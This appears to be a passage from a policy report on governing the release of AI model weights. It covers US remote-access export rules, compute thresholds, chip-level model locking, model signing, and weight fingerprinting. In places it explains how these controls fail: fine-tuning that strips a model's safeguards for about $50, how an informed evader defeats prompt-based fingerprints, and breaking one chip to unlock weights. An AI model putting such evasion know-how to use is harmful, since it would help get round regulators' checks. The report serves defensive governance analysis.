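For years American export law treated renting a chip differently from buying one. In January 2009 BIS issued an opinion that supplying computing capacity over a network was not subject to its export rules. The customer receives the results of a computation, and the chip stays where it is. BIS reaffirmed the opinion in 2014, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from a Washington law firm. BIS took a similar view of software that foreigners could use on an American server but not download.

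A Chinese laboratory could therefore use chips that it was not allowed to import. For example, a data-centre company in Malaysia could buy and install the chips, and engineers in Beijing could log in, upload their data and start training. The headquarters rule did not prevent this unless the Malaysian company was Chinese-owned. But BIS warned in May 2025 that a provider might need a licence if it knew the model was meant for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence.

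Congress has tried to change the law. The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act on 12 January 2026 by 369 votes to 22, and all the opposition came from Republicans, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *HR 2683 Passes in House* (2026). Bill Huizenga, a Republican from Michigan, argued in the debate that "you can't buy it, so you shouldn't be able to rent it either", as recorded in the Congressional Record's *Remote Access Security Act* (2026). PolicySoup's bill tracker, *H.R. 2683 (119th) Passage Likelihood*, lists it as with the Senate Banking Committee.

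The *Remote Access Security Act*, which the House of Representatives passed, would let the Commerce Department regulate a foreign person's use of a controlled item over a network if the Secretary of Commerce decides that the use could seriously threaten national security or foreign policy. It would not ban anything by itself. One of its sponsors told the House that it was aimed at people from Russia, Iran, North Korea and China, but the text that passed names no countries and would apply to any foreign person.

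Meanwhile, the administration was writing a rule under its existing powers. The Information's *Trump Administration Working on AI Rule to Curb China's Remote Access to Chips* reported that the work was under way by August. Tom's Hardware's *New US export controls reportedly target Chinese access to remote AI servers* described the draft as a cut-down version of Biden's diffusion framework and said companies might see it in September. The draft became part of the November rule on chip exports, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on the 19th.

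The rule mostly leaves the 2009 opinion standing and regulates the hardware behind the service. Exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre if they know it will supply a significant volume of computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. If a data centre takes on such a customer after receiving its chips, its owner or operator then needs a licence. Data centres that were already serving such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or risk losing future supplies.

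"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). That measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each operation. An H200 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so it scores roughly 15,800. The limit is therefore about 760 H200s, and the cluster reported for K3 would be 26 times the limit.

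Counting chips is much easier than estimating the compute of a training run, and an operator can do it before the job starts, without asking what the job is. But the rule exempts commercial recommender systems, which choose what to show people in online shops and on social media. These run on the same chips as language models, so an operator that serves a Chinese social-media company has to find out which of the two it is hosting. It will probably have to rely on the contract and the customer's word, backed by the sort of monitoring that Heim and colleagues describe.

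The rule also seems to miss chips that stay in the United States. It covers exports, re-exports and transfers within foreign countries, and a sale from one American company to another is none of these. The Remote Access Security Act would give Commerce power over those chips too. Now that the rule exists, this is probably the best reason for the Senate to pass the act.

The rule affected business quickly. Nvidia warned its customers that serving Chinese clients could expose them to legal action (Morales, *Nvidia warns customers of new US rule*, 2026). SemiAnalysis has counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since the rule came out (AIAIAI.FYI, *SemiAnalysis: US rule on Nov 19 closes remote-access loophole*, 2026), which suggests that much of the trade depended on Chinese customers. The figure doesn't show that any laboratory has had to give up a training run, and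 it is too early to expect such evidence because the licence deadline is still more than two months away.

### Fine-tuning slips under the threshold

Kimi K2.5 has 32 billion active parameters. By the usual formula, fine-tuning it on 100 million tokens would take 6 × (3.2 × 10¹⁰) × 10⁸, or about 1.9 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, which is about 520,000 times as much.

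The table compares that job with some full training runs. The last column shows how long each would take on 760 H200s, at the rate DeepSeek achieved per chip. That is roughly the most H200s that a foreign data centre can supply to Chinese customers without a licence.

| Job | Compute (FLOP) | Share of 10²⁵ | Time on 760 H200s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning Kimi K2.5 on 100 million tokens | 1.9 × 10¹⁹ | 0.0002% | 75 seconds |
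| Training DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 33% | 148 days |
| Training Kimi K2.5 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 58% | 260 days |
| Training Grok 4 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | 5,000% | 61 years |

The November limit would therefore rule out a training run like Grok 4's, but a laboratory could still train a model like V3 in five months. The limit would not affect the fine-tuning job, which needs only about 16 chip-hours and would cost about $50 at three dollars per chip-hour.

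A lower threshold doesn't solve this. One set at 10¹⁹ FLOP would catch anyone who ran a single H200 for a little over eight hours, including university students and hospitals adapting a model to their own records. The reports would also be nearly useless, because training a model to stop refusing dangerous requests can take the same number of chips for the same time as training it to summarise patients' notes. The two jobs differ in their training data, which the provider can't see.

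Some companies fine-tune models for customers, who upload the training examples. These companies hold the data and can screen it. But someone who wants to remove a model's safeguards can rent machines and do the fine-tuning themselves, or use their own computer if the model is small enough.

### Training on machines with many owners

Large training runs normally take place in one data centre, or in a few linked by very fast connections, because the chips exchange so much data. If a developer could split a run across machines all over the internet, each provider would see only a small job.

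Prime Intellect, an American start-up, finished a run of this kind in November 2024. It trained INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, on a trillion tokens, using machines that 30 contributors supplied across three continents. At most 112 chips ran at once. Each site trained on its own for 100 steps before sharing its changes, and sent one byte per parameter instead of the usual four. Together, these two measures cut the traffic between sites by a factor of 400.

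Covenant-72B, published in March 2026, was the largest such run up to then. Its developers trained the 72-billion-parameter model on about 1.1 trillion tokens, using machines that anyone could contribute without permission. The formula gives about 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, which is eight times INTELLECT-1's total but a seventh of DeepSeek-V3's and about a thousandth of Grok 4's.

If this kind of training keeps growing at the pace of those two runs, about fivefold a year, it would reach 10²⁵ FLOP in early 2028. Two runs are very weak evidence of a trend, and frontier training runs will be larger by then. Contributors also need good chips and somebody to organise them. Both organisers so far have worked in public, so a regulator could find them.

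For now, the method threatens the counting of chips more than control over frontier training. A laboratory could use it to join several ordinary data centres, each within a limit. The November rule partly covers this by adding together "linked data centers", meaning sites that share resources and balance work as a single whole. It is less clear that the definition covers sites run by unrelated companies and connected only by the customer's software. A government would need reports from all of those companies to notice the connection, and no American rule requires such reports.

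### Who would feel a cloud check

A know-your-customer scheme would have little effect on an American company that obeys the law, since the government can ask it what it is training. Officials could check the answer against the cloud provider's records, but those records would not stop the company from publishing the weights. A law-abiding Chinese company has more to lose, because any large rental of American chips abroad now depends on a licence held by someone else.

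An anonymous uploader needs too little compute to alter a model for the rental to trigger any alert. Universal identity checks would link each rental to a name, which might deter some people. But if an altered model later caused harm, investigators would have to pick out one customer from the many thousands who had rented a few chips that month, with no record of what any of them had done.

The check has the most effect on a laboratory whose government protects it, provided that the laboratory needs foreign data centres. AIAIAI.FYI reports that SemiAnalysis expects Chinese laboratories may train their models at home and use chips abroad to serve them. A laboratory that does so still needs a licence to run its own large service abroad. It is far from clear that it would need one if it published the weights and let foreign hosts serve the model, so the rule may add to any incentive to release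 weights that a chip shortage already creates.

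## Chips that keep weights encrypted until release is approved

A developer that gets past controls on chip sales and cloud rentals can still publish its model's weights. Under a proposal called model locking, the chip would encrypt the weights whenever they left the chip, and the developer could not publish a usable file until an outside body supplied the key. No chip on sale does this, although much of the technology exists for other purposes.

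### How a lock would work

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) describes model locking as part of a plan to halt dangerous training runs worldwide. Chip makers would add a secure processor that controls everything going into and out of the accelerator. During training, each accelerator works on an unencrypted piece of the model. When a piece leaves the chip, for example to be stored, the secure processor encrypts it.

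The developer can still train and test the model, because its other authorised chips can decrypt the pieces. But the file on its disks is useless on any other machine. The developer must apply to the oversight body to publish the model, and the body assesses the model's risks and grants or withholds a decryption key. The law would have to require locked chips for large training runs, and auditors would check that laboratories used them. The appearance of a locked model in public without approval would be clear evidence of a breach.

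Publication is irreversible, so the oversight body cannot take back its approval. Al Ramiah and colleagues also point out that a lock does not stop the developer from misusing the model internally.

The body could also approve a more limited release than publication. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) suggests encrypting weights so that only specific other chips can decrypt them. This would provide some of what people want from open weights. A foreign government, for example, could run a model privately with no risk of the developer cutting off its access, though it could not inspect the model, alter it or pass it on.

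### Who holds the key

Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that a national regulator, a treaty organisation or a group of safety evaluators could approve release. They also mention requiring several parties to agree. Cryptographers have known since 1979 how to split a key so that, say, any three of five holders can reconstruct it but two cannot.

Suppose each of five holders has a 5% chance of wrongly approving a dangerous model. A rule requiring three of the five to approve would let the model through only about 0.12% of the time. Now suppose each holder has a 20% chance of refusing a harmless model for unrelated political reasons. The three-of-five rule would block that model about 6% of the time, and a rule requiring all five to approve would block it 67% of the time. Both calculations assume that the holders decide independently, which allied governments would not.

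The cryptography is easier than organizing the approvals. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, found no prototype of a closely related idea, requiring several parties to approve a training run. Nobody has settled who would choose those parties or what should happen if one of them does not respond.

### Related designs

Offline licensing controls whether a chip works. A regulator signs a licence for a certain amount of compute, and the chip checks the signature without an internet connection. Once that amount is used up, the owner needs another licence. In one version Ansari describes, an unlicensed chip drops to 1% of its normal performance. Petrie's *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024) estimated that an update to firmware (the chip's built-in software) could add a basic version to existing chips with common security features within a year. A laboratory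 with a valid licence could still publish its weights.

Another approach limits how many chips can work together. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) discusses encrypting the links between chips, which would let an inspector confirm what chips form a cluster and could cap their number. Ansari describes a proposal to restrict traffic outside a pre-approved group of chips to less than one gigabyte a second. Training methods that need little communication between sites make such limits less useful.

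Remote attestation lets a chip prove what it is running. The chip uses a built-in secret key to sign a report on its firmware and software, much as it signs its reply in a location check. Nvidia's H100 can already do this. Attestation does not prevent anything by itself, but a lock could use it to check that a chip is authorised before sending it a key. Developers can also use attestation to certify which code and data produced a model, and a limited version of such certificates has been open source since 2023, according to Baker and colleagues' *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025).

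Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs, would combine these functions. In the design by Petrie and colleagues, a tamper-proof enclosure holds the accelerator, its memory and a "guarantee processor" that monitors all data going in and out. If someone tries to open the enclosure, it wipes the chip's secret keys and can permanently disable the chip. The owner might have to install new firmware every three months to keep the chip working, which would allow the chip's rules to change. Model locking could be one of those rules.

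| Design | What it controls | Status at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Remote attestation | Nothing directly; proves what a chip is running | On sale, but not secure enough to rely on against a hostile owner |
| Offline licensing | Whether a chip runs, and for how much compute | Detailed designs, but no AI chip that enforces a regulator's licence |
| Connection limits | How many chips can work together | Possible through data-centre cabling; only proposed for chips |
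| FlexHEGs | Any rule the guarantee processor can check | Proposed, with early work on parts such as tamper protection |
| Model locking | Where readable weights can go | Proposed as a publication control; encryption with the developer's own key is available |

The encryption is the most mature part of model locking. Cloud customers already use chips that keep data encrypted outside a protected area, so the data centre's owner cannot read it. Ansari, relying on a 2025 source, wrote that this encryption did not yet work across several accelerators. Nvidia now advertises it for racks of 72 chips in its Rubin generation. Epoch AI says Nvidia has recently started shipping that generation.

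The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), a set of requirements for protecting weights from the most capable attackers, calls for a similar design. Data should reach the accelerator encrypted, and the accelerator should encrypt it again before the host computer can read it. This protects a developer that holds the key against theft. The same hardware would prevent the developer from publishing the weights without a regulator's approval if the regulator held the key.

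Some researchers have tried to tie a model to particular hardware. *Locking Machine Learning Models into Hardware* (2024) distinguishes a soft lock, which makes a model slower or less accurate on unauthorised chips, from a hard lock, which makes it no better than random guessing. The start-up Taalas goes further by building a model's weights into a chip's transistors, as *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) describes. These methods make it harder for customers to copy a model, but the developer still has the original weights and can publish them.

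### Ways a lock could fail

A chip has to decrypt weights to use them, so encrypted weights are only as secure as the chip. Intel's SGX, a protected area in its processors, had a series of flaws that let attackers read or corrupt what was inside. Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) raises the same worry about encrypting weights for particular AI chips.

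The owner of a chip also has physical possession of it. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), says that commercial security features are not usually designed to withstand a well-funded attacker who has the hardware. It estimates that leading firms would need 18 months to four years to fix this.

Ansari thinks a government with a specialised laboratory could break into individual chips but not thousands of them, so hardware that reveals tampering to inspectors would be good enough, much as nuclear inspectors look for evidence of cheating. This argument is reasonable for limits on training, because an attacker would have to unlock a whole cluster, but it is much weaker for limits on publication. If all the chips share one key for a model, an attacker needs to break only one of them. Even if every chip had its own key, the attacker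 would need to break only the 14 or so H200s that can hold Kimi K3, instead of 20,000 chips. If inspectors find the damage a month later, the weights may already be public.

An engineer who cannot copy readable weights may still know the training method and have the data, and could repeat the training on unlocked chips. Someone at the chip maker who can sign firmware might sign a version without the lock. The model's answers also leave the chip unencrypted, so a competitor can distill them into its own model.

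Scher and Thiergart estimate that keeping weights inside the data centre where the developer trained them needs one to five years of research. Al Ramiah and colleagues cite this estimate for model locking, but keeping weights in the data centre does not require new chips, so model locking could well take longer.

Some chips will never have locks. Huawei can keep making chips without them, and Petrie and colleagues concede that any state able to produce chips could gradually leave an agreement by doing the same. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, about 10% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has ended up in China, including chips made there. Small models also run on ordinary graphics cards, which Scher and Thiergart consider probably impossible to bring under central control.

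### How long a mandate would take to cover most chips

The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, Epoch AI estimates. If this continues, and every new chip has a lock from the day a mandate takes effect, the locked share of all compute after *t* years will be:

locked share = 1 − 2.5⁻ᵗ

That gives 60% after one year, 84% after two and 94% after three. The share would reach 90% after about two and a half years.

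The formula leaves out chips that wear out or that owners replace. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* suggests that retirements make little difference while sales are growing this fast. SpaceDaily reported that critics of the AI boom put a chip's useful life at two or three years, while Nvidia puts it at four to six. Some last longer. The blogger Goedecke notes that Amazon's cloud business claimed in February 2026 that it had never retired a server with A100s, which Nvidia introduced in 2020.

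Slower sales growth would matter more. If sales stopped growing on the day of the mandate and every chip lasted five years, reaching 90% would take about 4.4 years.

Chip makers also have to develop the lock first, which CNAS estimates would take 18 months to four years. If work started today and sales kept growing as they do now, chips with the lock would make up 90% of compute sometime between the end of 2030 and the middle of 2033. Ansari cites an estimate of four years for the rollout alone, which would move that range to between the middle of 2032 and the end of 2034.

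Even 90% coverage would leave a lot of compute unlocked. Chip makers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*. Another year of growth at the same rate would bring the total to about 50 million. The cluster reported for K3 would be only about 0.04% of that total. A laboratory with the equivalent of one million H100s could do dozens of GPT-4-scale training runs at once, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*.

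Developers could keep training open models on old chips for years after a mandate. They would find it harder to keep up with the frontier, because the largest training runs usually move to new chips first. A firmware update could add a weaker lock to some old chips, but only if their owners installed it.

### Power over research

If the lock worked, whoever held the key could veto the publication of any model trained on locked chips. Ansari warns that central control over compute could help established AI companies keep out competitors, and that governments could use it to suppress academic and open-source research. Even a well-meaning safety body could become overcautious, since people would blame it for a dangerous release but rarely notice the useful research it had blocked.

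The Clipper chip, which the US National Security Agency promoted in the 1990s, is an unpopular precedent. It encrypted users' communications but had a built-in way for officials to read them. CNAS (2024) contrasts it with the Secure Enclave in Apple's phones, which protects the customer. A publication lock would not let officials read a laboratory's weights unless its designers added that ability. But like the Clipper chip, it would give someone else a key that the owner does not control.

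Petrie and colleagues accept that such a global system could be abused. They propose that several major states must approve every rule, so that no single government can use the system for its own political ends. They add that hardware used only to verify claims would give states no new power to coerce anyone. That is true, but such hardware would not stop a developer from publishing model weights.

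Requiring several states to agree protects governments from one another better than it protects researchers from governments. States that disagree about most things might still all prefer to keep a model private if it helped people avoid surveillance. More signatories also mean more chances for a harmless model to be held up, because the weights stay locked until enough of them approve. A permanent exemption for small training runs would probably do more for academic freedom. The "irrevocably allowed workloads" that Petrie and colleagues include among their possible rules could provide one.

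### What a lock would mean for each releaser

A law-abiding company would obey a publication ban even without a lock. The lock would mainly protect the company from thieves and from employees who publish on their own, but it would also keep existing weights private if the company later changed its mind or moved abroad.

A lock on the weights could keep an anonymous uploader from getting leaked frontier models. Export rules and cloud checks do little to stop that supply. But the uploader could still download any model that is already public, such as K3.1 Pro, and fine-tune it on unlocked chips.

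A laboratory with a protective government would try to avoid locked chips. The United States could make locks a condition of selling to China, and CNAS has suggested easing export limits for chips with suitable security features. Chinese buyers would then need foreign permission to publish the weights of their own models. Beijing is unlikely to welcome a chip with a known lock, since its internet regulator summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over suspected back doors in the H20, though Nvidia denied there were any. Beijing might order locks for Chinese chips if it decides to control exports of its laboratories' weights, but it would then decide which releases to approve.

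## Signing, registering and recognising model weights

Without locked chips, a government that wants to keep a model out of circulation has to tell firms to refuse it, and those firms need a way to recognise it. The file name and description are little help, because the uploader writes both. Large hubs also hold too many models to check by hand. Hugging Face had about 2.9 million model repositories in July 2026, according to *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026), which describes a tool for tracing the origin of a model's weights.

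Publishers can put hard-to-forge labels on their files, or a firm can examine the weights itself, which works even if the publisher does not cooperate.

### How signing works

In June 2025, the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, released a standard format for signing models. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) explains that a single signature can cover all of a model's files, including its weights and settings.

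The signing program first calculates a hash of every file, which is a short code that depends on the file's entire contents. Even a tiny change to the file produces a completely different hash. With SHA-256, a common method, the hash of the word "hello" begins 2cf24dba and the hash of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. The program then lists the files and their hashes in a manifest and signs the manifest with the publisher's private key. It stores the signature in a separate file, so signing does not change the model.

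Publishers can lose private keys, and users have to find out who owns a key. Sigstore, a free signing service, avoids both problems by using accounts that people already have. The publisher logs in, and Sigstore issues a short-lived certificate that links the account to a temporary key. Sigstore also records the signing in a public log called Rekor (Red Hat, *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore*). A company can watch the log for signatures that others make in its name.

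To verify a model, the user downloads it with its signature, recalculates its hashes and compares them with those in the manifest. If one byte of Kimi K3's 1.56 terabytes differed from the signed version, this comparison would fail. The user's software also checks that the signature came from the expected key or account. IBM tells users of its Granite models to check for a particular IBM email address.

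Nvidia, an early adopter, has signed all the models it publishes in its own catalogue, NGC, since March 2025, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. IBM signed every version of Granite 4.0 that it put on Hugging Face and still advertises signatures now that Granite has reached version 4.2, although its instructions call signing experimental. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes a more automatic system that Google tried on Kaggle, its model hub. In the prototype, Kaggle signs each model during the upload, using the uploader's Kaggle identity.

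These companies adopted signing to protect customers from tampering. Nobody designed it to restrict releases, and it shows.

### What a signature proves

A valid signature shows that whoever controlled a particular key or account signed exactly these files. It does not show whether the model is safe. In 2020, attackers inserted malicious code into an update from the software company SolarWinds, which then signed the update and sent it to customers. A developer can also sign a model that helps people make weapons.

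A signature also does not show that the signer had permission to publish the weights. Someone who stole a laboratory's weights could sign them with a new key, and the signature would still pass verification. The OpenSSF format accepts keys and certificates that people make themselves, so a valid signature may not identify the signer.

A regulator could show that it had approved a release by signing the same manifest as the developer, and any hub could then check both signatures. The format already has room for extra information, and Maruseac and colleagues hope to add training data sources, the hardware used and evidence of compliance. The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), another industry group, approved *Signing ML Artifacts*, a paper on tamper-proof records of this kind, in September 2025.

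### Blocklists and allowlists

A firm can screen models with a blocklist, which names the only models it must refuse, or an allowlist, which names the only models it may accept. Either list could identify models by their hashes, but hashes work very badly for blocklists.

A hub that checks uploads against a blocklist of hashes will accept a blocked model if its file has been changed at all. Suppose a model contains the weights 0.31, −0.12, 0.07 and 0.22, and someone compresses it by rounding each weight to the nearest tenth, which gives 0.3, −0.1, 0.1 and 0.2. The compressed model may work almost as well, but its hash is completely different. Converting the file to another format or fine-tuning the model for a few minutes also changes the hash. People routinely do all of these things, for example to fit a model onto a smaller computer, and most are not trying to evade anything.

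A hub that uses an allowlist accepts only files whose hashes are registered. It therefore rejects a forbidden model even after someone alters the file and changes its hash, but it also has to reject every harmless conversion and fine-tuned model until somebody registers it.

Some of that work could be automated. Liu and Tsai tested whether compressed files on Hugging Face could be reproduced bit for bit from the publishers' own full-precision versions, according to *Broken on Arrival* (2026). Where that is possible, the register's operator could repeat the conversion and approve the file if the hashes matched. This check would not help much with fine-tuned models, because the operator would need the training data and enough chips to repeat the training. Even then, small differences in the chips' arithmetic could change the hash.

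### Recognising an altered model

Fingerprinting recognises a model by features that survive such changes. Developers usually start training from random weights, and fine-tuning changes the finished weights only slightly. A model and its fine-tuned versions therefore share a detailed pattern in their weights that separately trained models almost never have in common.

Cosine similarity is a simple way to compare two lists of weights, *a* and *b*:

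similarity = Σ aᵢbᵢ ÷ (√Σ aᵢ² × √Σ bᵢ²)

It equals 1 if the lists are exactly proportional and is usually close to zero for long, unrelated lists. For the four weights above and their rounded versions, it is 0.995. Bin Adil and Aamir calculated it for a sample of weights from a copy of Mistral-7B, a small French open model, compressed to about four bits per weight. The copy scored 0.998 against the original and 0.003 against an unrelated model of the same shape. Their tool read only 149 megabytes of the 4.4-gigabyte file, so a hub could feasibly run it on every upload.

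*Model-intrinsic, Weight-level, and Training-free Spectral Fingerprinting for Large Language Models* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reduces a whole model to eight numbers. For one weight matrix in each layer, the method calculates whether a few directions dominate or many contribute. It then averages the results within eight groups of layers, from the first to the last. To compare two models, it takes the squared correlation between their lists of eight numbers. The table shows some of the paper's results from 29 pairs of models, alongside what a hash would show.

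| What happened to the model | Does the hash match? | Fingerprint similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Tuning Qwen2.5-7B to follow instructions | No | 1.00 |
| Adapting Qwen2.5-7B for writing code | No | 0.97 |
| Compressing Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to 4 bits | No | 0.93 |
| Removing 6 of Mistral-7B's 32 layers | No | 0.92 |
| Nothing in common (highest of 14 unrelated pairs) | No | 0.23 |

Fingerprints cannot detect distillation. DeepSeek made the small model R1-Distill-Qwen-7B by training an existing Qwen model on answers from its much larger R1. The result scored 0.98 against another Qwen model in the same tests because it inherited Qwen's weights. It contains none of R1's weights, so a hub ordered to block R1 and its descendants would find no match.

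A ban on a model also has to define which related models it covers. *Who Built This Model?* (Chen, Shang and Liu, 2026) compared more than 110 pairs of open models and could distinguish unrelated models, models of different sizes from the same series, and models fine-tuned from the same base. Earlier methods also recognised a shared base but had trouble telling the other two groups apart. Pairs from successive generations, Qwen2.5 and Qwen3, had an average score of 0.479, between the averages for unrelated models and for models from the same series. No measurement can determine whether a ban on one generation should cover the next.

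A second measure in the same paper tracks how much fine-tuning has changed a model. It fell from 0.976 to 0.889 as the researchers increased the fine-tuning data from a tenth of a standard dataset to all of it. The measure might help a hub notice a heavily altered model, but it would not show what the fine-tuning was for.

### Testing for common descent

A similarity score is hard to act on without knowing how often unrelated models reach it by chance. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) calculates that probability directly.

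Their test uses the fact that the units inside a layer have no natural order. Someone could shuffle them, along with their connections, and the model would give the same answers. If two models were trained separately, they should therefore look no more alike in their actual order than after a random shuffle. If one descends from the other, unit 1 in the first still corresponds to unit 1 in the second, and the actual order fits far better. When *k* of *T* random shuffles match at least as well as the actual order, the p-value is:

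p = (k + 1) ÷ (T + 1)

If none of 999 shuffles produces as good a match, p is 0.001, which is the probability of seeing such a good match if the models are unrelated. A faster version of the test can produce much smaller p-values with fewer shuffles.

Zhu and colleagues tried the tests on 21 models with the same architecture as Meta's Llama 2. Of the 210 possible pairs, 69 were related, and all 69 had extremely small p-values. One of the models had been trained on another 750 billion tokens, more than a third of the amount used for Llama 2. The tests also confirmed that Miqu-70B, a leaked model from Mistral, descended from Llama 2. A hub would face a similar problem if somebody uploaded a leaked model under a new name.

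The guarantee on the p-value holds only under certain assumptions about training, and the test can miss a deliberately disguised model. Zhu and colleagues built another test for disguised models and for models of different designs. Its values are not exact p-values, but they behaved like exact p-values on 141 unrelated pairs of models and were close to zero for every related pair they tried.

All these methods need the weights, but an inference host may keep its files private, so an inspector might have only the model's answers to examine. In *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) search for about 300 prompts that make the original model slightly prefer one word to another, then check whether a suspect model has the same preferences. They tested this on 463 further-trained and 230 compressed versions of five base models.

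With access to the probability of each word, the method found between 90% and 97% of the further-trained descendants, depending on the base model, and between 88% and 96% of the compressed ones. It wrongly matched at most 0.6% of unrelated models. With only the text of the answers, it found between 81% and 98% and wrongly matched at most 1.5% of unrelated models. The models it missed tended to have become much worse at standard tests, which makes the misses less worrying.

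The researchers also simulated deliberate evasion. Detection hardly fell when the evader knew only the general idea behind the method, but failed completely when the evader knew the test in full. An inspector would therefore have to keep the prompts secret, which would make it harder for an accused host to check the result.

### The cost of a false match

Bin Adil and Aamir's tool named the right parent for all 13 derived models in its main benchmark and made no false matches in 107 comparisons between unrelated models. This is encouraging, but the test was small enough that the true false-match rate could be as high as 2.8%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, checking 2.9 million repositories for a single forbidden model would produce about 80,000 false matches. Even a rate of 1%, one of those at which *Stemma* (2026) compares fingerprinting methods, would produce 29,000.

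The real number would be lower, because a hub could rule out many repositories by their size and design. But with a fingerprint of only eight numbers, unrelated models can also match by chance. If the numbers were random, about one unrelated pair in 3,000 would score above 0.9.

Exact p-values are a better basis for automatic refusal. If a hub refused a file only when the chance of a coincidental match was below one in a billion, it would expect about 0.003 false matches across all 2.9 million repositories. Since the exact test only compares models of the same design, a hub would probably use a quick fingerprint to find candidates, run the exact test where it could, and have a person review the rest.

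A public dispute in 2025 showed the harm of trying to identify copied weights without agreed methods. An anonymous group reported a correlation of 0.927 between part of Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B, and suggested that Huawei had copied Alibaba's model. Huawei denied this, and the group's analysis soon went offline. Bin Adil and Aamir write that people argued over the number for days before anyone compared it with the scores of unrelated models, which range from about 0.3 to 0.7. *AttnDiff* (2026) warns that wrong attributions could lead to legal accusations against legitimate open-source developers.

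Bin Adil and Aamir chose to let their tool miss some descendants rather than accuse the wrong people. For example, it reported no match for SOLAR-10.7B, whose developer had expanded an existing model from 32 layers to 48. A hub that faced fines for missing models, but no penalty for wrongly refusing them, would have good reason to set its threshold to catch more descendants, even if it also refused more unrelated models.

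### Registers and identity checks

An allowlist needs a register, and someone has to decide what each entry contains. The closest existing designs are meant to inform users rather than to license releases.

*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026. Almost all had a model card, the page on which a developer describes a model, but 15% gave no explicit licence and few explained which other models had shaped them. The paper proposes a standard safety card that would record the models a model was derived from, any training data generated by other models, the source of its safety training, and its safety test results.

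Developers would fill in these cards themselves, so someone would need to check the entries. Fingerprints could help confirm a claim about a model's ancestry, and signatures could show who made the claim. But a register would start with large gaps. Bin Adil and Aamir cite an earlier finding that more than 60% of models on Hugging Face have no parent model listed. If that is still true, about 1.7 million repositories would need new information before a strict allowlist could accept them.

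A register also has to identify the developer. Kaggle's prototype comes closest to a working identity check. It records which account signed a model and lets only authorised people sign for an organisation. But a Kaggle account is not a legal identity, so a government that wanted to hold someone responsible would need a passport or company number, as in the know-your-customer checks proposed for cloud providers.

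Responsibility could be hard to assign even if everyone who modified or shared a model were identified. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) points out that open models often go through many rounds of modification and redistribution, sometimes in several countries. Someone who uploads a later version may not know what was done to earlier ones.

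Identity checks would be hardest on people with good reasons to stay anonymous. The anonymous group that accused Huawei published an analysis rather than a model, but a researcher releasing a model as evidence against a powerful company might well want the same protection. A register could keep legal names private and show the public only pseudonyms, but contributors would then have to trust that their names were safe from hackers and from the government running the register.

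Checking identities only for models that descend from a restricted one would be less intrusive than universal registration, and seems a better compromise. A student could still upload a small model anonymously, unless its fingerprint matched something on the restricted list. However, someone whose model was falsely matched would lose their anonymity as well as their upload.

### An unsigned file still runs

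Signing a model has no effect unless somebody checks the signature. Anyone can delete the signature file and keep using the weights, and the usual programs for running models do not check for one. Nvidia's catalogue marks signed models with a badge but leaves verification to the user. An iPhone, by contrast, normally will not run an app without a valid signature, because Apple controls the operating system.

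For AI models, the refusal would have to come from hubs and inference hosts, or from chips that reject unlicensed weights. Checking the weights is not difficult. At one gigabyte a second, a host could hash all of Kimi K3 in 26 minutes and look up the result before offering the model to customers. Someone who already has the file and enough hardware can run the model without going through a host's check.

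### What recognition means for each releaser

A law-abiding company could sign and register its models with little trouble, and signatures would help its customers avoid fakes. Registration would probably cost small companies more than large ones, especially if each new version needed its own safety assessment. Registration would add little to a regulator's power over a law-abiding company, because the company already publishes under its own name.

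An anonymous uploader could leave a file unsigned or sign it from a throwaway account. A blocklist of hashes would be almost useless against such uploads, but fingerprints could catch a leaked model or an ordinary fine-tuned version of a banned one. A laboratory could give hubs the fingerprint of a model it had never released, so that they could recognise a leak on the day somebody uploaded it. Bin Adil and Aamir's fingerprints take up about 1.5 megabytes, so the laboratory would reveal a small sample of its weights, but far too little to run the model.

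A laboratory whose government protects it does not need to hide what it is releasing. Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in advance, so the original would be easy to recognise. A foreign register would not bind ModelScope or other hubs in China unless the Chinese government adopted it. Fingerprints would be more useful for identifying altered versions that other people later upload to American hubs under new names.

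## Model hubs and the removal of models

A fingerprint helps only if a firm acts on a match, and for published weights that firm is usually a model hub. Hubs have been removing models since at least 2019, so this control has a track record, unlike chip locks and registers.

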